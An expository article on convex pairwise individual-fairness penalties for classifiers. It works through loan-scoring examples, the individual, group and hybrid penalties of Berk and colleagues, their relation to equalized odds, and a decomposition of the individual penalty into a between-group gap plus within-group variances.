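# Convex pairwise individual-fairness losses on model logits

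## Background: classifiers, logits and two ideas of fairness

A pairwise individual-fairness loss is an extra term in the training objective of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. The term grows when the classifier gives very different raw scores to two people who had the same recorded outcome but belong to different groups, defined by a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* for linear and logistic regression, two long-established statistical methods of prediction. They had in mind fields like credit, hiring and criminal sentencing, where a model's output can decide what happens to a person.

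### Scoring a loan applicant

Suppose a bank wants to train a model to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. It has files on past borrowers, each of whom belongs to one of two sensitive groups, a and b. Each file has a label y, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if the borrower defaulted.

To keep the arithmetic small, let the bank know only two other things about each person, the number of years in the current job and the number of missed payments in the last two years. Logistic regression multiplies each of these features by a weight and adds up the results, together with a constant. The sum is the logit:

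z = w·x

Here w is the list of weights and x the list of features, with a fixed 1 added to x so that one of the weights can serve as the constant. (Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, write the constant separately, as z = w·x + b. It comes to the same thing.)

Say the weights are 0.3 per year in the job and −0.8 per missed payment, and the constant is 0.5. Ana, from group a, and Ben, from group b, both repaid. Ana has five years in the job and one missed payment, so z = 0.5 + 1.5 − 0.8 = 1.2. Ben has two years and two missed payments, so z = 0.5 + 0.6 − 1.6 = −0.5.

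A logit can be any real number, so the model passes it through the sigmoid function to get a probability between 0 and 1:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Ana's probability of repaying is 0.77 and Ben's is 0.38. Inverting the sigmoid turns a probability p back into the score ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the odds, and "logit" is the standard term for this quantity. Ana's logit of 1.2 therefore means odds of e^1.2, or about 3.3 to 1, in favour of repayment.

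The bank still has to decide whom to lend to. The usual rule is to approve a loan when the probability exceeds 0.5, which is equivalent to the logit being above zero. Under that rule Ana gets a loan and Ben does not. A more cautious bank could set its threshold at 0.8 and reject both without changing their scores.

### Training, penalties and convexity

The weights come from training, and training needs a measure of how wrong the model is. For logistic regression the usual measure is the logistic loss, also known as log loss or cross-entropy. For one person with predicted probability p and label y it is

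−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any given person. Ana and Ben both repaid, so their losses are −ln 0.77 ≈ 0.26 and −ln 0.38 ≈ 0.97. Ben's loss is larger because the model gave his repayment a lower probability. If Ana had defaulted, the loss would have been about 1.46. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss over all the files.

Nothing obliges the bank to minimise prediction error alone. It can add a second quantity, a penalty f, and choose how much that quantity matters:

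ℓ(w) + λ f(w)

Here ℓ is the prediction loss and λ is a number, zero or greater, that the bank picks before training. The most familiar use of this device is regularisation. A model that fits its training files too closely will learn chance patterns in them, and as Jurafsky and Martin explain, a penalty on large weights (commonly the sum of their squares) limits this overfitting. For example, if a model has a single weight w and its prediction loss is (w − 3)², the best weight is 3. Adding the penalty λw² changes the best weight to 3 / (1 + λ), which moves closer to zero as λ grows. It is 1.5 when λ = 1 and 0.5 when λ = 5.

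In a fairness penalty, λ is the fairness weight. It works the same way as in a penalty on large model weights, but Berk and colleagues stress that the purpose differs. A penalty on large weights is meant to improve predictions on new cases, whereas fairness is a goal in its own right, and the bank may have to give up some accuracy to achieve it.

Whether training can find the best weights depends on the shape of the objective. In the toy case, the graph of the loss (w − 3)² against the weight w is a bowl. If you join any two points on the bowl with a straight line, the curve between them never rises above the line. A function with this property is called convex. A curve with two dips of different depths is not convex, because a line from the bottom of one dip to the bottom of the other passes under the hump between them.

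Convexity is useful in practice because a convex curve cannot have a second, higher dip where a search could get stuck, though it may have a flat stretch at its lowest level. The standard search method, gradient descent, repeatedly measures the slope at the current weights and takes a step downhill. On a curve with two dips, it can settle in the higher one. Boyd and Vandenberghe write in their course slides for *Convex Optimization* that solvers handle convex problems reliably and efficiently, while local search on other problems gives no information about how far from the best answer it stopped.

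The logistic loss of a model with z = w·x is convex in the weights, though the loss of a neural network with several layers generally is not. If the penalty is convex too, so is the loss plus any nonnegative multiple of the penalty. Between any two points on its curve, each function lies on or below the straight line joining them, so their weighted sum lies on or below the same weighted sum of the lines.

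### Fairness between groups

Much of the early work on fairness compared groups. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 80 applicants in group a would repay, compared with 50 in group b. These shares, 0.8 and 0.5, are the groups' base rates.

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires the bank to approve the same share of each group. Write A for a person's group and Ŷ = 1 for an approval:

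Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to demographic parity. First, the bank could choose carefully in group a and more or less at random in group b, and still comply as long as it approved the same percentage of each. This can happen without malice, because the bank has few files on group b. Second, demographic parity forbids perfect prediction when the groups repay at different rates. If 80% of one group and 50% of the other would repay, a bank that approved exactly those people would break the rule.

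Their own proposal, equalized odds, asks for equality only among people with the same label:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

For y = 1, this means that the true positive rate, the share of repayers the bank approves, is the same in both groups. For y = 0, it means that the false positive rate, the share of defaulters the bank approves, is the same in both groups. Suppose the bank approves 72 of the 80 repayers in group a and 45 of the 50 in group b, along with 4 of the 20 defaulters in group a and 10 of the 50 in group b. The rates are 0.9 and 0.2 in both groups, so equalized odds holds, even though the bank approves 76% of group a and 55% of group b. A looser version, equal opportunity, requires only that the true positive rates be equal.

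The definition also applies to scores. If, among people with the same label, the distribution of scores is the same in both groups, then every threshold the bank might apply satisfies equalized odds. When the scores lack this property, Hardt and colleagues leave the trained model unchanged and adjust its output by giving each group its own threshold, sometimes with added randomness. This is a post-processing method, whereas a penalty inside the training objective is an in-processing method.

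Group rates are easy to compute because they depend only on labels, groups and decisions. In the example, the bank refuses five people in group b who would have repaid, and whether equalized odds holds does not depend on which five.

### Fairness between individuals

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011; conference version 2012) is the classic attempt to protect individual applicants. It predates equalized odds, which Moritz Hardt also helped develop. The paper starts from the ways demographic parity can hold while individuals are harmed. In one of its examples, a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a minority so that their failure will justify discrimination later. In a milder variant, a firm interviews enough minority candidates to pass an audit but takes little care to invite the strong ones.

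Their remedy is the principle that a fair classifier should treat similar individuals similarly, and they turned it into a formula. Let M be a classifier that assigns each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the possible outcomes. Then for every two people x and x′ it must satisfy

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

On the left, D measures how differently the classifier treats the two people. On the right, d measures how different the people are, for the purpose at hand. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition: outputs may differ by no more than a constant times the distance between inputs. (The constant here is 1, because any other value can go into the scale of d.)

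With only two outcomes, one natural choice of D is the difference between the two people's chances of approval. If the bank ran a lottery that approved Ana with probability 0.77 and Ben with probability 0.38, the difference would be 0.39, and the condition would allow it only if the distance between Ana and Ben were at least 0.39. A hard threshold approves Ana with probability 1 and Ben with probability 0, so the difference is 1. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, the condition would allow this only if Ana and Ben were the maximum distance apart.

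Several classifiers can satisfy the condition. One that treats everybody identically always does, but it is useless to a bank. So Dwork and colleagues look for the classifier that costs the bank least among those that satisfy the condition. They show that finding it is a linear program, a type of convex problem that computers solve efficiently.

Individual fairness does not guarantee fairness between groups. "Fairness Through Awareness" describes a minority whose members nearly all sit close together at the low end of a credit measure, far from most of the majority. A lender can treat similar people alike and still offer almost the entire minority worse terms. If the lender must also satisfy demographic parity, it has to offer much the same terms to everyone. The individual condition guarantees parity only when the two groups are already close under the distance d, meaning that one group's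 distribution can be turned into the other's without moving people far on average.

The definition depends entirely on the distance d but does not supply it. Dwork and colleagues called justifying the availability of the distance one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Ideally, d would express the truth about who is alike. Failing that, it would be society's best approximation, open to public argument, and they imagined a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing it. They noted that lenders already use credit scores as something like a distance. They also thought that machine learning could help to build d among members of the same group, but that comparisons between groups might need human insight. This is a problem because discrimination complaints are about comparisons between groups.

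Later writers mostly agree that defining the distance is the main difficulty. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) traces the principle to Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency, but notes that policymakers have to define the distance, which is hard. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) adds that in many realistic settings the right distance is not a simple function of the features in the files. Ana's and Ben's job histories and missed payments may not contain the information needed to judge how alike they are. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, report that applied work has used individual fairness less than group fairness because of this difficulty.

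### Letting the label decide

In 2017 Berk and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the label as the ground truth about a person's merit for the task and counting two people as similar if their labels were similar. Ana and Ben both repaid, so they count as similar for this loan, whatever their job histories. No regulator has to define a distance, because the bank already needs the labels to train its model. When the outcome is a quantity, such as the length of a prison sentence, similarity is a matter of degree, and pairs with closer outcomes get more weight.

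They also compared people only across groups. They call a pair with one person from each sensitive group a cross pair. Ana and Ben are a same-label cross pair because they share a label. The penalty has no term for two members of group a, however differently the model scores them. Dwork and colleagues had expected these cross-group comparisons to need human judgement, but this penalty uses the labels instead.

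Equalized odds also conditions on the label. Berk and colleagues wanted a similar criterion that would work for regression as well, where equalized odds is very hard to check because each exact value of a continuous outcome may appear only once in the data, leaving nobody to compare. They avoid this problem by weighting pairs by how close their outcomes are.

Finally, they replaced Dwork's hard limit with a penalty. The model may score Ana at 1.2 and Ben at −0.5, but the gap of 1.7 adds to the training objective, and it adds more when the fairness weight is larger. They computed the penalty from the logits and made it convex so that the whole objective stays convex. They assumed that the labels were correct, a choice other researchers have disputed. If the bank's files had wrongly recorded Ben as a defaulter, the penalty would not count the gap between him and Ana.

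## The loss and its two close relatives

Berk and colleagues built three penalties from the differences in logit between people in group a and people in group b. One squares each difference before summing, and the other two sum the differences before squaring. Under those two, positive and negative differences can cancel, so a bank can make up for scoring one repayer too low by scoring another too high.

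### The individual penalty

The penalty at the centre of the subject squares first:

individual penalty = (1 / (n_a n_b)) Σ_i Σ_j 1[y_i = y_j] (z_i − z_j)²

The index i runs over the n_a people in group a and j over the n_b people in group b, so the double sum covers each of the n_a n_b cross-group pairs once. As before, z is the logit w·x. The indicator 1[y_i = y_j] equals 1 when the two labels match and 0 when they differ, so pairs with different labels drop out. The loss therefore does not penalize a gap between the logits of a repayer and a defaulter, and the model needs such a gap to tell them apart.

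The squared difference is never negative and doesn't depend on which of the two people has the higher score. Ana and Ben, with scores of 1.2 and −0.5, contribute 1.7² = 2.89 to the sum. A pair twice as far apart would contribute 11.56, four times as much, so the widest gaps dominate. Benítez-Peña and colleagues give a general form that adds up absolute differences instead, so doubling a gap only doubles its contribution. The weights in that form usually depend on how close two people's features are, and both people in a pair can belong to the same group.

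For outcomes that are not simply yes or no, Berk and colleagues replace the indicator with a weight d(y_i, y_j):

(1 / (n_a n_b)) Σ_i Σ_j d(y_i, y_j) (z_i − z_j)²

They require d to be nonnegative and to decrease as the difference between the two labels grows. For binary labels, they use the indicator. For real-valued labels, such as the length of a prison sentence, they first rescale the labels to have mean zero and variance one, then set d = exp(−(y_i − y_j)²). The score w·x is then the prediction itself, with no sigmoid. Two people with equal sentences get a weight of 1, two whose sentences differ by one standard deviation get 0.37, and two whose sentences differ by two standard deviations get about 0.02. These weights are constants because the labels do not change during training.

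The letter d is easy to misread here because it is large for people who are alike, whereas in Dwork and colleagues' condition it was a distance. *Optimization Hierarchy for Fair Statistical Decision Problems* (2019), which restates the formulas to compare another method with them, calls d "some distance measure". Taken literally, this description would give two repayers a weight of zero and penalise the model for distinguishing repayers from defaulters.

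### Squaring after the sum

Moving the square outside the double sum gives the group penalty:

group penalty = ( (1 / (n_a n_b)) Σ_i Σ_j 1[y_i = y_j] (z_i − z_j) )²

The group penalty adds the signed differences, so a positive one can offset a negative one. For example, four borrowers who all repaid might have logits of 3 and 1 in group a and 2 and 2 in group b. The four cross pairs have differences of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Their squares average 1, so the individual penalty is 1, but the differences average 0, so the group penalty is 0. The borrower with a logit of 1 scored below both repayers in group b, but the group penalty doesn't reflect this because the borrower with a logit of 3 scored above them by as much. Berk and colleagues compare this to a notion of fairness in which false arrests in one racial group can compensate for false arrests in another.

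There is a second kind of cancellation, between labels, and a little algebra brings it out. Within one label, the average of z_i − z_j over all cross pairs is just the mean logit in group a minus the mean logit in group b. Call this gap g_1 for the repayers and g_0 for the defaulters. Let p_1 be the share of all cross pairs in which both people repaid, and p_0 the share in which both defaulted. Then

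group penalty = (p_1 g_1 + p_0 g_0)²

Suppose half of each group repaid, so that p_1 and p_0 are both 1/4. Suppose also that every repayer has a logit of 2 in group a and 1 in group b, and every defaulter has a logit of −2 in group a and −1 in group b. Repayers in group a then average one point above those in group b, while defaulters in group a average one point below those in group b, so the group penalty is (1/4 − 1/4)² = 0. A bank with its cut-off at 1.5 would still lend to all the repayers in group a and none of those in group b.

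The two gaps can cancel even if they differ in size. With base rates of 0.8 and 0.5, as in the earlier lending example, p_1 is 0.4 and p_0 is 0.1, so a gap of +0.25 among repayers cancels a gap of −1 among defaulters.

The hybrid penalty prevents this by squaring once for each label. Write n_{a,y} for the number of people in group a with label y, and n_{b,y} likewise:

hybrid penalty = Σ_y ( (1 / (n_{a,y} n_{b,y})) Σ_{i,j: y_i = y_j = y} (z_i − z_j) )² = g_1² + g_0²

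With gaps of +1 and −1, the hybrid penalty is 2. Differences within a label still cancel, so for the four repayers with logits of 3, 1, 2 and 2 the hybrid penalty is 0, like the group penalty. Berk and colleagues note that the two terms can have different weights when one label matters more. A bank worried mainly about refusing good borrowers could put more weight on g_1².

Bechavod and Ligett (2017), in *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification*, arrived at the same formula while aiming for equalized odds. Because error rates are awkward to optimise directly, they penalised the gap in mean w·x between the groups, separately for each label, in a squared version and an absolute-value version. With equal weights, the squared terms for the two labels add up to the hybrid penalty. They treated the penalty as a proxy for the difference in error rates, training models with different penalty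 weights and then choosing among them by the actual difference.

All three penalties sort the cross pairs into buckets, average the signed differences in each bucket, square the averages, and add up the squares. The averages may need weights. The individual penalty uses one bucket per pair, the hybrid penalty uses one per label, and the group penalty uses a single bucket for all pairs. Berk and colleagues mention that other groupings are possible, including ones that leave some pairs out.

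### Why the group penalty is never larger

Let D_ij = 1[y_i = y_j](z_i − z_j), which is 0 when the labels differ. The individual penalty is the average of D_ij² over all cross pairs, because squaring an indicator does not change it. The group penalty is the square of the average of D_ij over the same pairs.

Jensen's inequality states that, for a convex function, the value at an average is never more than the average of the values. The square is convex, which settles the matter:

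(average of D)² ≤ average of D²

This is also easy to check directly. Let m be the average of D across cross pairs. The variance of D, which is the average of (D − m)², cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives the average of D² minus m². So the individual penalty exceeds the group penalty by the variance of D. For the four repayers, m is 0 and the variance is 1, so the variance accounts for the whole individual penalty.

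Berk and colleagues give the inequality in passing and call group fairness "strictly less costly" for any particular model. This is nearly right, but the two penalties are equal when D is the same for every cross pair, for example when everybody has the same logit.

The proof carries over when the weight d is at most 1, because then (d(z_i − z_j))² is no larger than d(z_i − z_j)². Both of Berk and colleagues' weights meet this condition, but their definition also allows larger weights. If every pair had a weight of 4 and a difference of 1, the individual penalty would be 4 and the group penalty 16.

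### What to divide by

The inequality does not cover the hybrid penalty as Berk and colleagues define it. In the earlier example, with repayers at 2 and 1 and defaulters at −2 and −1, every same-label cross pair differs by one point, but only half of all cross pairs share a label, so the individual penalty is 0.5. The hybrid penalty, which is supposed to be more lenient, is 2, four times as large.

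The hybrid penalty can be larger than the individual one because their divisors differ. Berk and colleagues divide the individual and group penalties by the number of all cross pairs, n_a n_b, but divide each term of the hybrid by the number of pairs with that label. If the bank instead averaged the squared differences within each label and added the two averages, the individual penalty would also be 2. Jensen's inequality would then apply within each label, so the hybrid could never exceed the individual penalty.

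The bank could offset some changes of divisor by adjusting the fairness weight λ. For example, dividing the individual penalty by the number of same-label pairs would double it here, from 0.5 to 1, and halving λ would cancel this. (The group penalty would quadruple, because its divisor is inside the square.) But a λ tuned on one dataset may weight fairness differently on another, because the share of cross pairs with the same label varies. That share is 82% if 90% of each group repays, but only 18% if 90% of one group and 10% of the other repay.

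Averaging label by label is a more serious change because no choice of λ can reproduce it. Suppose 5% of each group defaults. Pairs of defaulters then make up 0.25% of cross pairs, and pairs of repayers about 90%. The original formula therefore gives a mean squared gap among repayers 361 times as much weight as the same gap among defaulters, while averaging label by label gives the two equal weight. This could matter more than the choice of λ to a bank that cares how its model treats people with a rare outcome.

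The number of pairs is also a practical problem. Berk and colleagues' version of the COMPAS data, records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, has 3,373 people, 1,455 of them in the smaller group. That makes about 2.8 million cross pairs. They used a random sample of cross pairs twice the size of the smaller group, or 2,910 here. They report that more pairs did not substantially improve the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and that far more made their solver unstable with the individual penalty on binary labels. *Optimization Hierarchy for Fair Statistical Decision Problems* also reports that the double sum required too much computation on large datasets, and estimates it from 10% of the data. For binary labels, the group and hybrid penalties can be computed from the mean logits and head counts, without the pairs. The individual penalty also depends on how widely the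 logits spread around those means.

### More than two groups

Berk and colleagues say in a footnote, without elaborating, that the extension to more than two groups is straightforward, whereas *Optimization Hierarchy* treats the method as usable only with a two-valued attribute. One can easily extend the penalty by summing it over every pair of groups, or by comparing every group with a single reference group and summing the results, but these are different penalties. Suppose the mean logits of repayers are 0 in the reference group, +1 in a second group and −1 in a third. Each comparison with the reference gives a squared gap of 1, but the reference-group penalty leaves out the squared gap of 4 between the other two groups.

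Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, found no consensus on how to judge several groups together. They predicted which kidney patients would progress to end-stage disease and penalised gaps in the true positive rate between each group and a reference group, computing the rate from probabilities instead of logits. They tried three ways of combining the gaps: an average weighted by group size, an average with equal weights, and the maximum. Suppose groups of 900, 90 and 10 patients have true positive rates 0.02, 0.05 and 0.40 below the reference. The size-weighted average is only about 0.03 because it gives little weight to the smallest group, which has the largest gap. The equal-weight average is 0.16 and the maximum is 0.40.

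Gaps can also cancel between groups in Nakamoto and colleagues' training loss, because it adds up signed gaps and a group that does better than the reference lowers the total. When they score the finished models to choose the penalty weights, they set negative gaps to zero, so one group's advantage cannot offset another's shortfall.

### One shared model or one per group

The formulas so far use one list of weights w for everybody. In this setting, the group is not one of the model's features, and training uses it only to compute the penalty, so two applicants with identical features get identical logits whatever their groups.

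Berk and colleagues also allow a separate model for each group, with weights w_a and w_b. The difference for a cross pair becomes w_a·x_i − w_b·x_j, and nothing else in the formulas changes. The bank has to know an applicant's group when it makes the decision, and two people from different groups with identical files can get different scores. In return, the best pair of models does at least as well on the training objective as the best shared model, since w_a and w_b can be equal. This assumes that any penalty on large weights is the same for a shared model as for two models with those same weights.

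Part of that freedom makes the group penalty easy to satisfy. Separate models have separate constants, so the bank can raise or lower every logit in group a by the same amount c. This adds c to both g_1 and g_0, and some value of c always brings p_1 g_1 + p_0 g_0 to zero. The shift doesn't change the order of applicants within each group, though it may increase the prediction loss. The hybrid penalty is harder to remove this way, because a shift brings it to zero only if the two gaps are equal. With gaps of +1 and −1, any shift increases the penalty. For example, adding 1 to both gaps makes them 2 and 0, which raises the penalty from 2 to 4.

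### A confusion in the literature

Later work has sometimes described one of these penalties and printed the formula for another. *Fair Machine Unlearning* (Oesterling, Ma and colleagues, 2024) starts from Berk and colleagues' loss to develop a method for deleting people's data from a trained model. The formula it prints for the fairness term is the group penalty, since the square is outside the double sum. However, the paper describes the term as penalising the pairwise difference in logits between people who share a label but not a group, which sounds like the individual penalty. It adds that the term "directly optimizes for Equalized Odds" because it covers both labels.

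This is not a misprint, because their later algebra depends on it. They expand the square into a sum over sets of four people, where each term multiplies the difference for one cross pair by the difference for another. Some of these products are negative and cancel positive ones. The individual penalty would involve only two people per term, and no term could be negative.

The term also does not directly optimise equalized odds. In the example with gaps of +1 and −1, the term is zero, but a cut-off at 1.5 gives a true positive rate of 1 in group a and 0 in group b. The hybrid penalty would be nonzero here. Even a hybrid penalty of zero would not guarantee equal rates, though, because groups with equal mean logits can still have different shares of people above a cut-off.

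Oesterling and colleagues evaluated their models with a sound measure, the absolute equalized odds difference. It averages the absolute gaps in approval rates for the two labels, so the gaps cannot cancel each other. In the example, it is 0.5. Their experimental results therefore do not rest on the description of the loss.

Two variants in their appendix relate more clearly to the criteria they are named after. The version for equal opportunity keeps only pairs in which both people have label 1, so differences at that label can't cancel against differences at another. The version for demographic parity drops the indicator, which leaves the squared difference between the two groups' overall mean logits. Setting d to a constant in Berk and colleagues' general formula has the same effect, and they point out that this recovers an older regression criterion called equal means.

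The same error can appear in the definition of equalized odds. Benítez-Peña and colleagues state the criterion correctly in words, but their formula requires the average of the signed gaps in the two rates to be near zero. If a bank approves 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in group a, and 70% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in group b, the gaps are +0.2 and −0.2 and their average is zero. Taking absolute values before averaging gives 0.2.

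## What the loss measures

Much of the individual penalty can come from differences within each group, although the penalty looks like a measure of how differently a model treats two groups. For binary labels, a few lines of algebra separate the within-group part from the between-group part.

### A gap plus two spreads

Start with one label, say the repayers. Let μ_a and μ_b be their mean logits in the two groups, and g = μ_a − μ_b the gap between them. Each person's logit is the group's mean plus a deviation, so z_i = μ_a + e_i in group a and z_j = μ_b + f_j in group b. The squared difference for a pair is then

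(z_i − z_j)² = (g + e_i − f_j)² = g² + e_i² + f_j² + 2g e_i − 2g f_j − 2e_i f_j

Averaging over all pairs of repayers gives g² + v_a + v_b. The first term is g² for every pair. The average of e_i² is v_a, the variance of the logits in group a, and the average of f_j² is v_b, the variance in group b. The next two terms average to zero because the deviations in each group do. The last term also averages to zero because every e_i is paired with every f_j exactly once, so the average product equals the product of the averages.

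The same holds for the defaulters. Each label counts in proportion to its share of all cross pairs, π_y = n_{a,y} n_{b,y} / (n_a n_b), which is the quantity written p_1 or p_0 earlier. Adding up the labels gives

individual penalty = Σ_y π_y [ (μ_{a,y} − μ_{b,y})² + v_{a,y} + v_{b,y} ]

The squared gaps are the ones in the hybrid penalty, though with weights π_y. The variances are new. The formula also saves a lot of computing, since the bank needs only a head count, a mean and a variance for each combination of group and label. For the COMPAS data, that's twelve numbers in place of 2.8 million pairs. (A random sample of pairs, like the one Berk and colleagues used, matches the formula only on average. The formula also doesn't cover real-valued labels as it stands, because the weights then vary from pair to pair.)

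The variance terms can make the penalty larger for groups with identical logits than for groups with different ones. Suppose everybody in a small sample repaid, and the logits are 3 and 1 in both group a and group b. Any cut-off approves the same share of each group. But the four cross pairs have differences of 0, 2, −2 and 0, whose squares average 2. In the formula, the gap is 0 and each variance is 1. The earlier example, with 3 and 1 in group a and 2 and 2 in group b, has a penalty of only 1.

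If both repayers in group a have a logit of 2.5 and both in group b have 1.5, the penalty is again 1, all of it from the gap between the groups. A cut-off at 2 would approve both repayers in group a and neither in group b, yet this model's penalty is half that of the model that treats the groups identically.

The spread can easily dominate in less extreme cases too. If the gap is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1 in each group, for both labels, the bracket is 0.25 + 1 + 1 = 2.25. Closing the gap completely would cut the penalty by 11%, while multiplying every logit by 0.9 would cut it by 19% and only narrow the gap to 0.45.

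### Measures that subtract the spread

Statisticians have a standard way to compare two distributions without this problem. The energy distance takes the average distance between a member of one group and a member of the other, doubles it, and subtracts the average distance between two members of the same group, once for each group:

2 E|Z − W| − E|Z − Z′| − E|W − W′|

Here Z and Z′ are independent draws from the logits of group a, W and W′ are draws from group b, and E stands for the average. The result is zero when the two groups' logit distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

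The individual penalty contains only the cross-group part, with squared distances. If we put squared distances into the energy distance as well, the average across groups is g² + v_a + v_b, and the average between two draws from the same group is twice that group's variance. So the result is

2(g² + v_a + v_b) − 2v_a − 2v_b = 2g²

The variances drop out, along with everything else except the gap in means. The measures for the three small samples are as follows.

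| Logits in group a | Logits in group b | Individual penalty | Energy distance | Energy distance with squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Only the ordinary energy distance ranks the three samples as a person comparing the groups would expect. The squared version does not detect the difference between the groups in the second row, where the means are equal but a cut-off at 2.5 would approve one repayer in group a and none in group b.

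Machine learning has a parallel measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two values are. The squared MMD is the average similarity within group a plus that within group b, minus twice the average similarity across groups. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues, 2012) proves that the energy distance is twice the squared MMD when the kernel matches the distance. The result covers distances raised to any power above 0 and up to 2, so the squared distance is the limiting case. In the paper's simulations, higher powers were better at detecting a difference in means, and lower powers were better at detecting finer differences in shape.

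Chung, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Fairness via Maximum Mean Discrepancy Regularization on Logits Space*, turned this into a fairness penalty. For each label, they compute the squared MMD between the groups' logits, using a Gaussian kernel, exp(−(z − z′)² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The squared MMD is zero only when the two groups' logits have the same distribution. If this holds for every label, every threshold satisfies equalized odds. They trained a neural network to predict whether annotators had labelled celebrities in photographs as attractive, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The penalty reduced the equalized-odds gap from 23.7 to 2.5 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 82.6% to 80.8%. With age as the sensitive attribute, the gap fell only from 20.7 to 11.2 points. These results show that matching distributions can work,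 but not that it works better than the individual penalty, because the paper did not compare the two.

Subtracting the within-group terms can make the loss non-convex, and logistic regression would then lose its guarantee of finding the best weights. For example, with one person in each group, the Gaussian version is 2 − 2exp(−(z_i − z_j)² / 2σ²), which isn't convex because it levels off near 2 as the two logits move apart.

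Newer penalties keep the same three-part structure. The measure in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines similarity within each group with similarity across groups, but takes logarithms first. It also reaches its minimum only when the groups' distributions are equal. The individual penalty belongs to a different family because it can be above zero even when the distributions are equal.

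### What a larger fairness weight does

A model that gives everybody the same score has no gaps between scores, so its penalty is zero. Berk and colleagues note that this holds for all three of their penalties. On all six of their datasets, the models converged to the best constant predictor as the fairness weight λ grew.

A one-feature example shows how this happens. Suppose the bank records only whether a borrower has a steady job (x = 1) or not (x = −1). In both groups, half the borrowers have a steady job, and 75% of them repaid, compared with 25% of the rest. The model has a single weight w and no constant term, since by symmetry the best constant is zero. The logit is therefore w for people with a steady job and −w for the others. Without a penalty, training gives w = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which match the actual repayment rates.

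The two groups are the same in every respect here, so there is no gap for any value of w. But three quarters of the repayers have a logit of w and one quarter have −w, which makes the variance 0.75w² in each group. The defaulters are the mirror image, with the same variance. Each label accounts for a quarter of the cross pairs, and the individual penalty comes to

¼(0.75w² + 0.75w²) + ¼(0.75w² + 0.75w²) = 0.75w²

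This loss is the usual squared penalty on large weights, multiplied by 0.75. Setting the slope of the training objective to zero gives σ(w) + 1.5λw = 0.75. The probability for someone with a steady job falls from 0.75 at λ = 0 to 0.65 at λ = 0.1, 0.54 at λ = 1 and 0.504 at λ = 10. By then the bank has lost nearly all the information in its only feature, and the groups are no more equal than before.

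In the limit, everyone's predicted probability of repaying is the share of all borrowers who repaid, here 0.5. If two groups of equal size had repayment rates of 0.8 and 0.5, it would be 0.65. A bank with a threshold of 0.5 would then lend to everyone, and a bank with a threshold of 0.8 would lend to no one.

Besides a constant score, the individual penalty is also zero when all repayers share one logit and all defaulters share another. A model that predicted the labels perfectly could meet this condition without losing any accuracy, which is why Berk and colleagues considered whether their penalties were only "an unusual proxy for standard accuracy". They answered that perfect predictors almost never exist in practice, and that between two models of similar accuracy, the penalty is lower for the one that treats similar people in different groups more alike. With imperfect features, though,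 a linear model usually can't bring the repayers' logits closer together without also bringing them closer to the defaulters' logits, as happens in the steady-job example.

### Individual fairness or ordinary shrinkage?

One can defend the variance terms as the whole point of an individual notion of fairness. In the example with logits of 3 and 1 in both groups, a repayer in group a scored two points below a repayer in group b, and the opposite gap in another pair does not make up for hers. Because the penalty does not let such gaps cancel, it exceeds the squared gap in means by the sum of the variances.

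Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, make a more general case for counting inequality within groups. They give each person a benefit of 1 for a correct decision, 2 for an undeserved approval and 0 for an undeserved refusal, then apply an index that economists use for income inequality. The index is exactly the sum of inequality between groups and inequality within them. Limiting the total therefore limits both parts, whereas limiting only the between-group part can increase inequality within groups. They prove that, at a given level of accuracy, minimising the between-group part alone must make the total worse unless the classifier with the lowest total also has the smallest between-group part.

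This supports including the spread, but not the way the individual penalty does it. Speicher and colleagues object that releasing every defendant before trial would satisfy Dwork and colleagues' condition. Speicher and colleagues' index is positive in that case, because people who didn't deserve release get a larger benefit than people who did, but the individual penalty is zero. The penalty also gives each person in the smaller group more influence on the spread terms, because it weights v_a and v_b equally whatever the group sizes. If 900 repayers are in group a and 100 are in group b, each person in group b has nine times as much influence on those terms as each person in group a.

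The variance terms may do no more than ordinary shrinkage, pulling the model towards smaller weights and less confident scores as any regulariser does. Some evidence comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) tried penalising the squared difference in logits between random pairs of training images, most of them from different classes. Averaged over independent random pairs, this penalty is twice the variance of the logits. It unexpectedly made the models much harder to fool on two image datasets. They suspected that the logits had simply become smaller, so they penalised the size of the logits directly, and on a dataset of handwritten digits this worked better than the pairing. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) likewise argues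 that pairing an image with its altered copy works mainly by regularising the logits.

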